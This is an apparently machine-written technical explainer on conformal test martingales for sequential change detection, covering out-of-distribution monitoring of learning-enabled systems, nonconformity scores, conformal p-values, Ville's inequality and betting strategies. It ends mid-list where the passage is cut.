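# Conformal test martingales and sequential change detection for monitoring learning-enabled systems

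## What a sequential monitor does and why it accumulates evidence

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with observations arriving one at a time from a process that may change without notice. It aims to raise an alarm soon after a change and seldom before one. A conformal test martingale does this without a model of the data before or after the change. It ranks each new observation against others and treats the ranks as outcomes of a fair game of chance. It then tracks how much a gambler would have won by betting that the game had stopped being fair, and large winnings are evidence of a change.

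One use of a sequential monitor is to track learning-enabled systems, which are physical or software systems in which a trained model does part of the perception, prediction or control. Good test results predict performance in operation only while the inputs resemble the training and test data. A typical neural network does not reliably indicate when its inputs stop resembling that data.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a simulated car that crashes when conditions move outside the range of its training data. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images 20 times a second, and a controller uses that estimate to brake. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, and all 8,160 training images came from settings between 0 and 20.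 Within that range, the network's average error on test images was 0.56 m. In one run, the car started at about 97 km/h and stopped 1.98 m short of the obstacle. In another, the rain setting rose past 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the obstacle. The rain had no effect on the car's physical behaviour, so the collision came from the distance estimate alone.

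In the example, images from rain settings up to 20 are nominal data, produced while the system works under the conditions it was built and tested for. Images from heavier rain are out-of-distribution inputs. The rain in the simulator thickens gradually, so the cutoff at 20 is a convention of the experiment, and real changes are often gradual too. The changepoint is the moment when the distribution of the data changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, write it as a number T, where observations 1 to T follow one distribution and later ones follow another. T is infinite if nothing changes. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between the changepoint and the alarm. A delay of 20 frames is one second, in which a car at 97 km/h covers 27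 m.

### Why a test on every frame fails

The obvious monitor tests each frame by itself. It gives the image a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the image looks compared with reference data. It then converts the score into a conformal p-value, which is the score's rank among reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A small p-value means the image looks unusual, and the monitor raises an alarm if the p-value falls below 0.01.

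On nominal data each frame then has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, which at 20 frames a second means an average of 12 false alarms a minute. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten seconds would be 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so false alarms arrive in clusters, but the average is still 12 a minute. Cai and Koutsoukos show such a cluster in one of their nominal runs, where the monitor's network badly reconstructs a speed-limit sign the car is approaching, and the p-values drop until the car has passed it.

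Lowering the level for each frame helps only to a limited extent. To hold the chance of a false alarm to 5% over an hour of driving, or 72,000 frames, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 72,000. The monitor would then react only to an image that looked stranger than about 1.4 million nominal images, and the engineers would need that many nominal images. No fixed level above zero works for an endless stream, because a false alarm is certain to occur eventually if the frames are independent.

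Statisticians call this problem peeking. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces it back to the 1940s, when Feller noticed that researchers on extra-sensory perception were collecting data until their results became significant. Anscombe later called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice persists. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Psychologists can avoid the problem by not checking early, but a monitor must check every frame, so it needs a measure of evidence that stays valid under repeated checks.

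### What a conformal band can and cannot do

If the system works in episodes of known length, engineers can control the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode by reducing its scores to a single number, the largest. A robot arm picking up a cup for ten seconds, for example, produces 200 scores at the same frame rate, of which only the maximum is kept. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this as the simple, conservative version. Suppose engineers record the largest score in each of 99 nominal episodes and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these maxima. A new nominal episode's maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 5%. This is the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the episode, because the 200 scores are tested with a single comparison.

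A constant threshold is inefficient when scores naturally rise and fall during a task. Most current work therefore uses a conformal band, a threshold that may vary with time and that engineers set from the scores of nominal episodes. In *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robotic manipulation, the threshold at time t is μ_t + qσ_t, where μ_t is the average score at that time over successful episodes and σ_t measures the usual spread around it. For each calibration episode, one computes the largest value of (score − μ_t)/σ_t, and q is the 1 − α quantile of these maxima. Each episode still contributes one number, as with a constant threshold, and the guarantee is the same. *SAFE* (2025) states it as a chance of at most α that a flag is raised at any time during a successful episode.

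The band ends at a fixed time step, but a car on a motorway or a pump in a water plant has no set stopping point. If we split the endless stream into windows, false alarms still accumulate, though more slowly. One-minute windows that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm produce three false alarms an hour on average.

A threshold on individual scores can also miss weak evidence that persists. The threshold has to sit above nearly all the peaks that nominal episodes reach, so a light fog that makes every image slightly unusual, but none extreme, may never raise a score above it. Two hundred slightly odd frames in a row are very strong evidence of a change, but a rule that tests each score separately ignores most of that evidence. A monitor for such cases has to add up the evidence across frames and still control false alarms over an unlimited time.

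### A gambler who bets against "nothing has changed"

The monitor tests the hypothesis that observations are exchangeable, meaning that they have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are the standard case. Ho (2005), in *A Martingale Framework for Concept Change Detection in Time-Varying Data Streams*, gives the intuition that a data point from after a change would stand out among its new neighbours if it were moved to before the change. In a stable stream, no such move would be noticeable.

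If the monitor ranks each observation among all those so far and breaks ties at random, the conformal p-values of an exchangeable stream are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose a gambler doubts this and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each p-value appears, the gambler stakes all current wealth on a bet whose payoff is never negative and equals the stake on average if the p-values are uniform. The wealth after t rounds is the product of the t payoffs per unit staked.

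*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) uses, among others, a simple bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the p-value is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise. On nominal data the two results are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. If fog then pushes 70% of the p-values into the lower half, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.7 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.076 per frame on average. At that rate the wealth grows from 1 to 100 in about 61 frames, or three seconds, even if no single p-value is small enough to attract attention.

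A process like this wealth is a martingale when nothing has changed, meaning that its expected next value, given the history so far, equals its present value: E[M_t | history] = M_{t−1}. For a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present value, as when the house takes a cut. A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, and a conformal test martingale is one that comes from betting on conformal p-values.

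Vovk (2020) points out in *Testing randomness* that if the gambler could use the raw observations, the only process that is fair under every exchangeable distribution would be a constant one. Useful bets exist because the gambler sees only the p-values, which hold less information, and because ties are broken at random.

Vovk also demonstrates this on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, whose order is known not to be random. A gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the digits in their original order ends with 4.71 × 10^18. When Vovk shuffles the digits, which makes them exchangeable, the same strategy ends with 0.0142. Risky bets in a fair game usually lose money like this, and only rare large wins keep the average capital at 1. A gambler who has played through a long nominal stretch may therefore have almost no capital left when the change comes.

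### Ville's inequality

How much wealth should count as an alarm? Jean Ville answered the question in 1939. If M is a test martingale or test supermartingale, then

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the stream runs. A threshold of 100 lowers this bound to 1%.

This is because no rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable. Suppose a thousand gamblers each start with 1 unit, bet against a thousand nominal streams, and walk away on reaching 20. Their combined wealth starts at 1,000 units and on average can never be higher than that, so on average at most 50 of them can have left with 20. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) gives the proof in three lines. Let τ be the first time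 the wealth reaches 1/α, and stop the game at τ or at a fixed time m, whichever comes first. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches 1/α with probability at most α times its mean, so P(τ ≤ m) is at most α times the mean wealth at stopping. That mean is at most 1 by the optional stopping theorem. Hence P(τ ≤ m) ≤ α for every m, and letting m grow without limit gives P(τ < ∞) ≤ α.

Evidence with this property is called anytime-valid because its error guarantee holds whenever one chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the data. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (Williams, 2026) explains that one can therefore peek at the results, stop early or keep collecting data without raising the false-alarm probability. Williams uses recordings from the mouse brain, where a model that uses the animal's head direction bets against a baseline that ignores it. The stronger the signal,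 the sooner the wealth reaches the threshold of 20. This takes roughly 120 milliseconds of data for a nerve cell strongly tuned to head direction and about 11 seconds for a moderately tuned one. For a weakly tuned cell, the wealth never reaches 20.

The gambler must still fix each bet before seeing the p-value it concerns, and the guarantee assumes that the nominal data are exchangeable, which consecutive camera frames are not. Ville's inequality also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a change. According to Vovk, the construction automatically protects against false alarms, but the power to detect a change depends on the score and the bets, and no theorem can supply a good score. If an occasional false alarm does little harm, users can instead require a long average run length, the expected number of observations before the first false alarm, and get quicker detection.

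### Where the idea comes from

Change detection grew out of quality control in factories. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM rule, which adds up evidence from successive items and raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest earlier level. Such rules are optimal when the distributions before and after the change are known, which is rare in practice. Vovk and colleagues removed that requirement in 2003 with the first online tests of exchangeability by betting. Two years later Ho turned their test into a change detector. On two simulated streams of 100,000 points, with a change every 1,000, the detector found more than 95% of the changes at the thresholds Ho tried. On one stream, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 82% to 100% as the threshold increased from 4 to 100.

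In 2017, Volkhonskiy and colleagues reduced the method's computation by scoring new observations against a fixed training set, and made it react faster by keeping the logarithm of the wealth from falling below zero. In their simulations, where the mean of Gaussian noise shifts, the delays were comparable to those of detectors with imprecise knowledge of the distributions before and after the shift. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos applied the approach to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They replaced the older scores, which required storing the training data or estimating densities, with neural networks fast enough for camera images. For most of this history, researchers proved that false alarms were controlled but studied detection speed through simulation. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas have now developed the theory of the delay, proving that the standard detectors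 can be very slow and constructing faster ones.

### The steps of building a monitor

The algorithm of Volkhonskiy and colleagues runs from reference data to score, p-value, bet and threshold, and Cai and Koutsoukos keep the same order. With the engineering work at either end, the steps are these:

1. Collect nominal data that cover the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and decide on the reference set: a fixed collection, or one that grows with the stream.
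2. Choose a nonconformity score that reacts to the changes that matter and is quick enough to compute between one observation and the next.
3. Convert each new score into a conformal p-value.
4. Choose a betting function, which is a nonnegative function on the interval from 0 to 1 that integrates to one. Its value at the p-value is the factor by which the wealth changes.
5. Choose the alarm rule. It may use the plain product of the bets, or a version that discounts or restarts old bets so that past losses do not hide a new change.
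6. Derive the threshold from the guarantee one wants, either a probability of ever raising a false alarm or an average run length.
7. Run the monitor on nominal recordings that played no part in building it, to see whether correlation between observations has broken the guarantee, and on recordings with known changes, to measure the delay.
8. Decide what follows an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos have in mind a switch to another controller or to a human supervisor. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such monitors, leaves the response out of the martingale code on purpose: the alarm means that evidence of a change has built up, and whether to retrain or recalibrate the model is a separate choice.

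## Choosing a score and computing conformal p-values

A monitor starts by reducing each observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, to a single number. It cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of that number unchanged, whichever betting strategy it uses. For the false-alarm guarantee to hold, the scoring rule only has to treat all observations alike, regardless of their order.

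Vovk defines a nonconformity measure as a function that maps a sequence of observations z_1, …, z_n to a sequence of scores α_1, …, α_n. The score α_i measures how strange z_i looks as a member of the group. Reordering the observations must reorder the scores in the same way, without changing their values. Almost any machine-learning algorithm can supply such a measure.

### The main kinds of score

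The oldest scores use distances, such as the average distance from an observation to its k nearest neighbours in the reference data. For the labelled postal digits, Vovk divides the distance to the nearest digit with the same label by the distance to the nearest digit with a different label, so a 7 scores above 1 if it is closer to a digit with another label than to any other 7. Neighbour distances can miss a change in how often each kind of observation occurs. If a car built for motorways and town streets suddenly drives only on town streets, every image may still have neighbours as close as before.

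A distance can also break the symmetry requirement by accident. Vovk tries the tangent distance, which is designed to tolerate small distortions of a digit. In standard implementations, the distance from x to x′ can differ from the distance from x′ to x. Efficient code tends to treat the two as equal, which makes the p-values invalid. Vovk fixes this by averaging the two distances.

A reconstruction score is the squared difference between an input and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild nominal inputs, but its training does not ensure that it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. A lens that fogs over completely produces a plain grey image, which may be very easy to rebuild and so receive a low score. The opposite error occurred in the braking simulation, where the speed-limit sign was harmless but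 received a high score.

Other networks learn to map nominal inputs close to a fixed point c, and the score is the squared distance from the network's output to c. A network that maps every input to c would fit the training data perfectly, but its score would be useless because it would be zero for every input. To avoid this, Cai and Koutsoukos leave out bias terms and bounded activation functions. They copy the network's starting weights from a trained autoencoder and set c to the network's average output before training it further. Even a well-trained network of this kind can map an unfamiliar input close to c, because it was trained only on nominal inputs.

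If the monitored model is a classifier, its own uncertainty takes almost no computation to measure. For class probabilities q_1, …, q_K, one measure is the entropy −Σ q_k ln q_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all classes are equally likely. Entropy doesn't detect confident mistakes, because it is as low when the classifier gives 99% to the wrong class as when it gives 99% to the right one.

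One can also fit a density model p̂ to the nominal data and use −ln p̂(z) as the score. This score can miss serious faults, because the most probable point under a model can be very unusual to observe. Suppose a system has 100 independent sensors with standard Gaussian readings. The sum of their squares has mean 100 and standard deviation about 14. If all the sensors fail and return 0, the sum drops to 0, but the readings are at the peak of the density and get the lowest possible score. Their p-values are then close to 1, so the martingale falls if the monitor bets only on small p-values. Bets on other departures from uniformity can still detect this fault.

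### Ranking a new score

Vovk's randomised conformal p-value for the nth observation is

p_n = (#{i : α_i > α_n} + θ_n · #{i : α_i = α_n}) / n,

where # means "the number of", i runs from 1 to n, and θ_n is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The new observation belongs to the group, so the second count is always at least 1.

Suppose nine earlier frames have reconstruction errors of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.52, and the tenth frame has an error of 0.35. One score is larger than 0.35, and two scores equal it, counting the new one. If θ_10 is 0.6, the p-value is (1 + 0.6 × 2)/10 = 0.22. Other draws of θ_10 would give p-values between 0.1 and 0.3. If the tenth frame's error were 0.60 instead, it would be the largest score, and the p-value would be θ_10/10, which is below 0.1.

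The tenth frame now joins the reference set, and the next count is out of eleven. Early p-values hold little information, and the first is just θ_1. A monitor can avoid this slow start by beginning with nominal data. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) proves that the p-values are still independent under the null hypothesis if the growing set starts from earlier calibration data and the score is symmetric.

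Bhattacharyya and Ramdas count the smaller scores instead of the larger ones, so a large score gives a large p-value. The p-values have the same distribution on nominal data under either convention.

### Why the p-values are independent and uniform

The central theorem is that if the observations are exchangeable and the random numbers θ_n are independent of them and of each other, then the p-values p_1, p_2, … are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. This is surprising because each p-value reuses all the earlier observations.

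Exchangeability makes the six possible orders of three observations with different scores equally likely. If we insert the observations one at a time into a line sorted by score, the second can go into two places and the third into three, and each of the 2 × 3 combinations corresponds to exactly one of the six orders. Every combination therefore has probability 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3, so the two insertion places are independent and each is uniform. The nth insertion place corresponds to an interval of width 1/n, and the p-value p_n is a random point in that interval, determined by θ_n. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use this argument for any number of observations. When scores tie, θ_n also randomizes among the tied places.

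This picture assumes that each observation keeps its score, but a nearest-neighbour distance can change whenever the group grows. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) has a proof that covers that case too:

1. Suppose an observer knows which n observations came first, though not in which order, and also knows everything that came later.
2. By exchangeability, each of the n is equally likely to have come last. The rank of the last one is therefore uniform, and so is p_n once θ_n has filled in the gaps.
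3. A symmetric score ignores the order of the first n observations, so the observer can already work out the ranks behind all later p-values.
4. Hence p_n is uniform even for someone who knows every later p-value. Since this holds for every n, the p-values are independent.

If no scores tie, one can leave out θ_n and count the new observation in full. The p-values are still independent, but p_n then takes only the values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1.

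### What the gambler may look at

The p-values are unpredictable only to someone who has seen only the earlier p-values. Suppose the observations are uniform between 0 and 1, the score is the observation itself, and the first observation is 0.95. The second p-value falls in the lower half only if the second observation exceeds the first, which has a 5% chance. A gambler who knew the distribution and saw the 0.95 would bet on the upper half and win 95% of the time, even though the distribution has not changed. The odds would be even if the gambler saw only p_1, which is pure noise.

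Vovk remarks that, for someone who sees the raw observations, only a constant process is fair under every exchangeable distribution. A stream drawn entirely from the post-change distribution also contains no change, so bets based on raw data would have to be fair under that distribution too. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that if a wealth process uses the raw data and is a test supermartingale under every unchanged distribution in a broad class, an alarm raised when wealth reaches 1/α has probability at most α of going off, even if a change occurs.

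Replacing the raw data with p-values does not always hide the data. Vovk notes that in a stream of zeros and ones, the first observation determines whether the wealth rises or falls, so anyone watching the wealth could work out the data unless ties are broken at random.

Engineers may watch the camera images as much as they like, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches a given threshold. But the bets may depend only on earlier p-values, so engineers cannot raise the stakes when the images start to look foggy.

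### Why the score cannot be refitted freely

Retraining the score on all past observations can make the p-values invalid, even though the new score is fixed before the next observation arrives. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the counterexample of a score that is 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other. If the data are continuous, exact repeats never occur, so the newest observation always scores 1 and all earlier ones score 0. The p-value in Vovk's formula is then θ_t/t, which is always below 0.01 from the hundredth observation on. The simple bet of Volkhonskiy and colleagues multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when the p-value is below one half, so the wealth passes 100 by the fifteenth observation at the latest, even though the distribution of the data has not changed.

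An autoencoder retrained on all past frames behaves like a mild version of this score. It was trained on the old frames but not on the new one, so the new frame tends to have the larger error. One standard fix is to include the new observation in the training data and rescore the whole group, which restores the symmetry but requires retraining at every step. The other is to train the score once on separate data and then keep it fixed. With ready-made software, the score may change after training without the user noticing. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* warns that several detectors in the Python anomaly detection library PyOD, including ECOD and COPOD, do not apply a fixed function after training, so their conformal p-values are invalid.

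### Fixed calibration sets and the p-value of zero

With a fixed score, the simplest scheme ranks every new observation against the same n calibration scores, which come from nominal data that played no part in training. The Python package uses

p = (#{calibration scores ≥ new score} + 1) / (n + 1).

If the new observation and the calibration data are exchangeable, then for every t, the chance that p ≤ t is at most t. This holds for each p-value separately, but p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, which complicates the betting guarantee.

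Some published monitors leave out the two 1s. Cai and Koutsoukos divide the number of calibration scores at or above the new score by n. In the example with nine earlier frames, a new error of 0.60 then gives 0/9 = 0. A valid p-value should almost never be exactly 0, but this one is 0 whenever the new score exceeds every calibration score. On nominal data, that happens with probability 1/(n + 1) if scores do not tie. With their 2,040 calibration images and 20 frames a second, it would happen about once every 102 seconds on average.

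A common bet multiplies the wealth by εp^(ε−1), where ε lies between 0 and 1. This factor is infinite at p = 0, so a single harmless frame with such a p-value would raise an alarm at any threshold, and a running product would stay infinite from then on. Averaging over many values of ε, as Cai and Koutsoukos do, does not help, because the factor is infinite for every ε below 1.

Counting the new observation fixes the fault, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/(n + 1). With ε = 0.5 and 2,040 calibration images, one frame can multiply the wealth by at most 22.6. This version suits bets with higher payoffs for smaller p-values, since rounding p upwards only lowers their average payoff, but it is unsuitable for bets on large p-values. For example, the bet 2p should have an average payoff of 1, but with 99 calibration scores the average is 1.01, which gives the gambler a small edge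 on nominal data.

Randomising removes that edge. One counts the calibration scores strictly above the new one, adds θ times the number of tied scores including the new one, and divides by n + 1. The result is exactly uniform for a nominal observation. It can be arbitrarily close to 0 but has zero probability of equalling 0. The Python package can also smooth the calibration scores with a density estimate, which gives very small p-values from few data, but this option is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee.

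### How much information a score discards

How fast can evidence grow once a score is in place? The limit is the KL divergence, the average of ln(dP_1/dP_0) over observations from the post-change distribution P_1. The ratio dP_1/dP_0, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable an observation is after the change than before it. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that

KL(scores after ‖ scores before) ≤ KL(P_1 ‖ P_0),

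and that, when the right-hand side is finite, the two sides are equal exactly when the likelihood ratio is a function of the score. The left-hand side is also the divergence of the post-change p-values from uniformity, as long as the reference set is large and consists of pre-change data.

A delivery robot's position error might have east and north parts that are independent standard Gaussians. If a software fault replaces the east part with its absolute value, the likelihood ratio of the post-fault to the pre-fault distribution is 2 for positive east errors and 0 for negative ones. The KL divergence of the full post-fault error distribution from the pre-fault one is therefore ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

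- The east error as a score keeps all of it. Every p-value after the fault lies in the lower half, so the best bet doubles the wealth each time and passes 100 after 7 observations.
- The sum of the east and north errors keeps ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193. Even the best bet now needs about 24 observations.
- The total distance from zero keeps nothing. Removing a minus sign does not alter the distance, so the p-values are uniform before and after the fault, and no betting function can make money from them.

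The total distance fails here, although it is a natural choice that ranks errors exactly as the density score does and is also a distance to a centre. It fails because it merges observations that the fault affects differently. At any given distance, half the nominal errors have a ratio of 2 and half have a ratio of 0, so the average is 1, which is no evidence. The general proof uses the same averaging.

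These rates also assume that few post-change observations have entered a growing reference set. According to Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the p-value computed r observations after a change at time T can be off by up to (2r + 1)/T, on top of the sampling error in the reference data. For 50 observations after a change at time 10,000, this bound is about 0.01.

### Learning the score from earlier ranks

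The likelihood ratio would be the ideal score, but it depends on two unknown distributions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas estimate it while the monitor runs, and they avoid the refitting problem by learning only from earlier p-values. They start from a fixed base score, cut the stream into short blocks, and draw a histogram of the p-values in each completed block. After a change, a tall bin shows which range of ranks has become unusually common, and its height estimates the likelihood ratio there. In the next block, they reorder the ranks so that those in the tallest bins come last.

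Suppose the four quarters of the interval from 0 to 1 contain 2, 9, 7 and 2 of the 20 p-values in a block, as might happen when a frozen camera keeps producing middling scores. The second quarter is the fullest, so it swaps places with the fourth, and a new p-value of 0.30 becomes 0.80. Large values now correspond to the p-values that have recently been too frequent, so the monitor needs only bets that favour large values.

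Cutting the interval into equal pieces and rearranging them leaves a uniform variable uniform, provided that the arrangement does not depend on the variable. On nominal data each p-value is independent of the earlier ones, so the arrangement can safely depend on them. Basing it on the earlier raw observations is unsafe, as the score that memorises old values shows.

The method cannot recover information that the base score discards. In the robot example, it would find only flat histograms if the base score were the total distance. The optimality theorems therefore assume a base score that gives every possible observation a different number. Such a score exists in theory even for images, but it could give similar images widely separated ranks, and a coarse histogram would then group dissimilar images in the same bin.

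The published settings are also impractical. After a million observations, a block contains only four p-values. The histogram has a single bin, and so rearranges nothing, until about 10^111 observations have arrived. Under the settings for a target average run length, the target would have to be that large for the histogram to have more than one bin. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any rearrangement based only on earlier p-values, so engineers can use longer blocks and more bins, but the theorems about delay may not hold for those choices. The paper's simulations use a fixed score, so they give no evidence of how well a learned one performs.

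## Choosing how to bet on the p-values

A betting function f is nonnegative and integrates to 1 over [0, 1]. On nominal data the p-values are uniform, so this integral is the average factor by which each bet multiplies the wealth, which makes the bet fair.

The gambler may pick a new function f_n before each p-value, using the earlier ones. The wealth after n steps is

S_n = f_1(p_1) · f_2(p_2) · … · f_n(p_n).

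On nominal data p_n is uniform and independent of the earlier p-values, so

E[S_n | p_1, …, p_{n−1}] = S_{n−1} · ∫₀¹ f_n(p) dp = S_{n−1}.

The wealth is therefore a martingale whichever functions the gambler picks. The choice affects only how fast the wealth grows after a change and how fast it shrinks before one.

### Power bets

The earliest conformal martingales used f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5 this is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 125, which triggers an alarm at a threshold of 100.

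With ε = 0.5 the gambler breaks even at p = 0.25. The break-even point rises with ε but never reaches 1/e, about 0.37, so every power bet of this kind loses on every p-value above 0.37. Some changes produce mostly large p-values. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of noisy images of a few ideal shapes in which the noise fades over time. The new images look more typical than the old ones, so their p-values gather near 1 and the gambler's capital shrinks throughout a real change.

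The gambler also loses wealth on nominal data. For a uniform p-value, −ln p averages 1, so the average change in log wealth per step is ln ε + (1 − ε). For ε = 0.5 that is −0.693 + 0.5 = −0.193. At 20 frames a second, a minute of nominal driving typically leaves the gambler with about 10^−101 of the starting wealth, and having to win that back delays detection when a change comes. Bolder bets lose more, with an average loss in log wealth per step of 1.40 for ε = 0.1 but only 0.005 for ε = 0.9.

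A bold bet can keep losing even after the change, because wealth grows only if −ln p averages more than −ln ε/(1 − ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.5. Suppose the score is a standard Gaussian variable whose mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The average of −ln p then rises from 1 to only 1.19, so the bet with ε = 0.5 loses about 0.10 in log wealth per observation, while the bet with ε = 0.9 gains about 0.014.

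### Mixing over the exponent

Since the size of the change is unknown, the gambler can spread the starting money over all exponents and leave each account to run by itself. The total is the simple mixture,

M_n = ∫₀¹ (εp_1^(ε−1) · … · εp_n^(ε−1)) dε.

An average of martingales is a martingale, so the guarantee still holds, and after a change the account with the most suitable exponent soon dominates the total. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a finite version in one of their simulations, with five equal accounts at ε = 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The average wealth is always at least a fifth of the best account's, so not knowing the best of the five exponents lowers log wealth by at most ln 5, or 1.61, over the whole run.

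On nominal data the accounts near ε = 1 hardly bet, so the simple mixture shrinks roughly like 1/√n instead of exponentially. For the 9,298 postal digits, 1/√n is about 0.01, and the mixture ended near that value when Fedorova and colleagues shuffled the digits. A single account with ε = 0.5 would typically have ended near 10^−780. However, the mixture's remaining money is in the accounts that bet least, so it can still be slow to respond to a large change that comes late.

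The mixture inherits the one-sidedness of its parts. It gains from an excess of small p-values and from nothing else.

### The simple jumper

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use straight-line bets instead: f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. The first setting bets on small p-values, the last on large ones, and with ε = 0 the money sits idle. The simple jumper works as follows:

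1. Put a third of the starting wealth into an account for each setting.
2. Before each p-value, take 1% out of every account and share the total equally among the three.
3. When the p-value arrives, multiply each account by its own bet.
4. Add up the accounts to get the new wealth.

Redistributing the money among the accounts does not change the total, so the game stays fair. It also keeps some money in every account, so the strategy can reverse direction if the p-values tend to be low at first and high later.

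A single p-value can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so the jumper needs at least 12 observations to reach 100, however extreme the p-values are. In return, one odd but harmless frame does little damage, and an account that bets loses an average of only 0.045 per nominal step, before any sharing.

If the p-values have mean m, a straight-line bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(m − 0.5) on average. When a change leaves m at 0.5, the average factor stays at 1 and the log wealth tends to fall. The jumper therefore misses changes that concentrate the p-values symmetrically at both ends or in the middle.

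*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) fills this gap by replacing the straight line with Legendre polynomials, a family of increasingly wavy curves that each integrate to zero. The second-degree bet is 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1). It makes money on p-values near 0 or 1 when ε is positive, and on p-values near the middle when ε is negative. On simulated p-values crowded symmetrically near 0 and 1, the straight-line jumper lost money, while the second-degree jumper's capital grew exponentially.

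The number of accounts needed to bet on several degrees at once grows exponentially with the number of degrees. With five settings per degree, four degrees need 625 accounts, and each receives a tiny share of the money that moves at every step. Hallberg Szabadváry uses a separate small jumper for each degree and combines their wealth-weighted average settings into one bet. For three degrees, this takes 15 accounts instead of 125.

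### Estimating the bet from past p-values

How good can a bet be? If the p-values after the change have density ρ, a fixed bet f increases the log wealth per observation by

∫₀¹ ρ(p) ln f(p) dp = KL(ρ ‖ uniform) − KL(ρ ‖ f)

on average. The first term is the most that any bet can earn from these p-values, and the second is the price of betting on the wrong shape. Choosing f = ρ brings that price to zero. Vovk points out that this is the continuous form of Kelly gambling, the rule by which a bettor at the races maximises long-run growth. Reaching a threshold b takes roughly ln b divided by the growth rate.

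On nominal data ρ = 1, so the same formula gives a rate of −KL(uniform ‖ f), which is negative for every bet except f = 1, the decision not to bet. Any monitor that can gain wealth after a change therefore loses log wealth on average before it.

Fedorova and colleagues estimate the density ρ from the p-values seen so far and use the estimate as the next bet, which gives what they call a plug-in martingale. An ordinary kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every data point, is poor near 0 and 1 because the curves there extend outside the unit interval. They therefore add mirror images of the p-values reflected about 0 and 1, fit the density to the enlarged sample, restrict it to the unit interval and rescale it to integrate to one.

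The plug-in bet can exploit any stable departure from uniformity, including p-values near 1 and several separate peaks. Fedorova and colleagues prove that its long-run growth rate is at least that of any fixed, positive, continuous bet. The theorem assumes that the p-values settle into a distribution with a positive continuous density and that the density estimate converges to it. These assumptions fit a stream with one changepoint badly. Just after the change, nearly all past p-values come from before it, so the estimate is nearly flat. If the reference set grows, it gradually absorbs post-change observations, and the p-values drift back towards uniformity.

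A histogram serves the same purpose with less computation. Vovk divides the interval into B bins and starts each with C imaginary p-values, which keeps early bets close to 1. If n real p-values have arrived and n_i of them fell in bin i, the bet on that bin is (C + n_i)/(C + n/B). With ten bins, C = 10 and 100 past p-values, if the next p-value falls in a bin that holds 30 of them, the capital is multiplied by (10 + 30)/(10 + 10) = 2.

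Vovk tried the histogram bet on 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company, whose p-values tended to be large. The final wealth was 100.50, compared with 0.00841 when the absences were shuffled. Other choices of attributes, score and bins raised the final wealth to 3,446.75, but none of these versions produced strong evidence before about the 650th absence. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) builds its monitor on a Krichevsky–Trofimov variant of the histogram bet.

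### The best bet when both distributions are known

An engineer who knew the distributions before and after the change could calculate ρ instead of estimating it. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) derive the resulting bet in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*. Let Q_0 and Q_1 be the two distributions, with densities f_0 and f_1.

1. Score each observation z by its likelihood ratio L(z) = f_1(z)/f_0(z).
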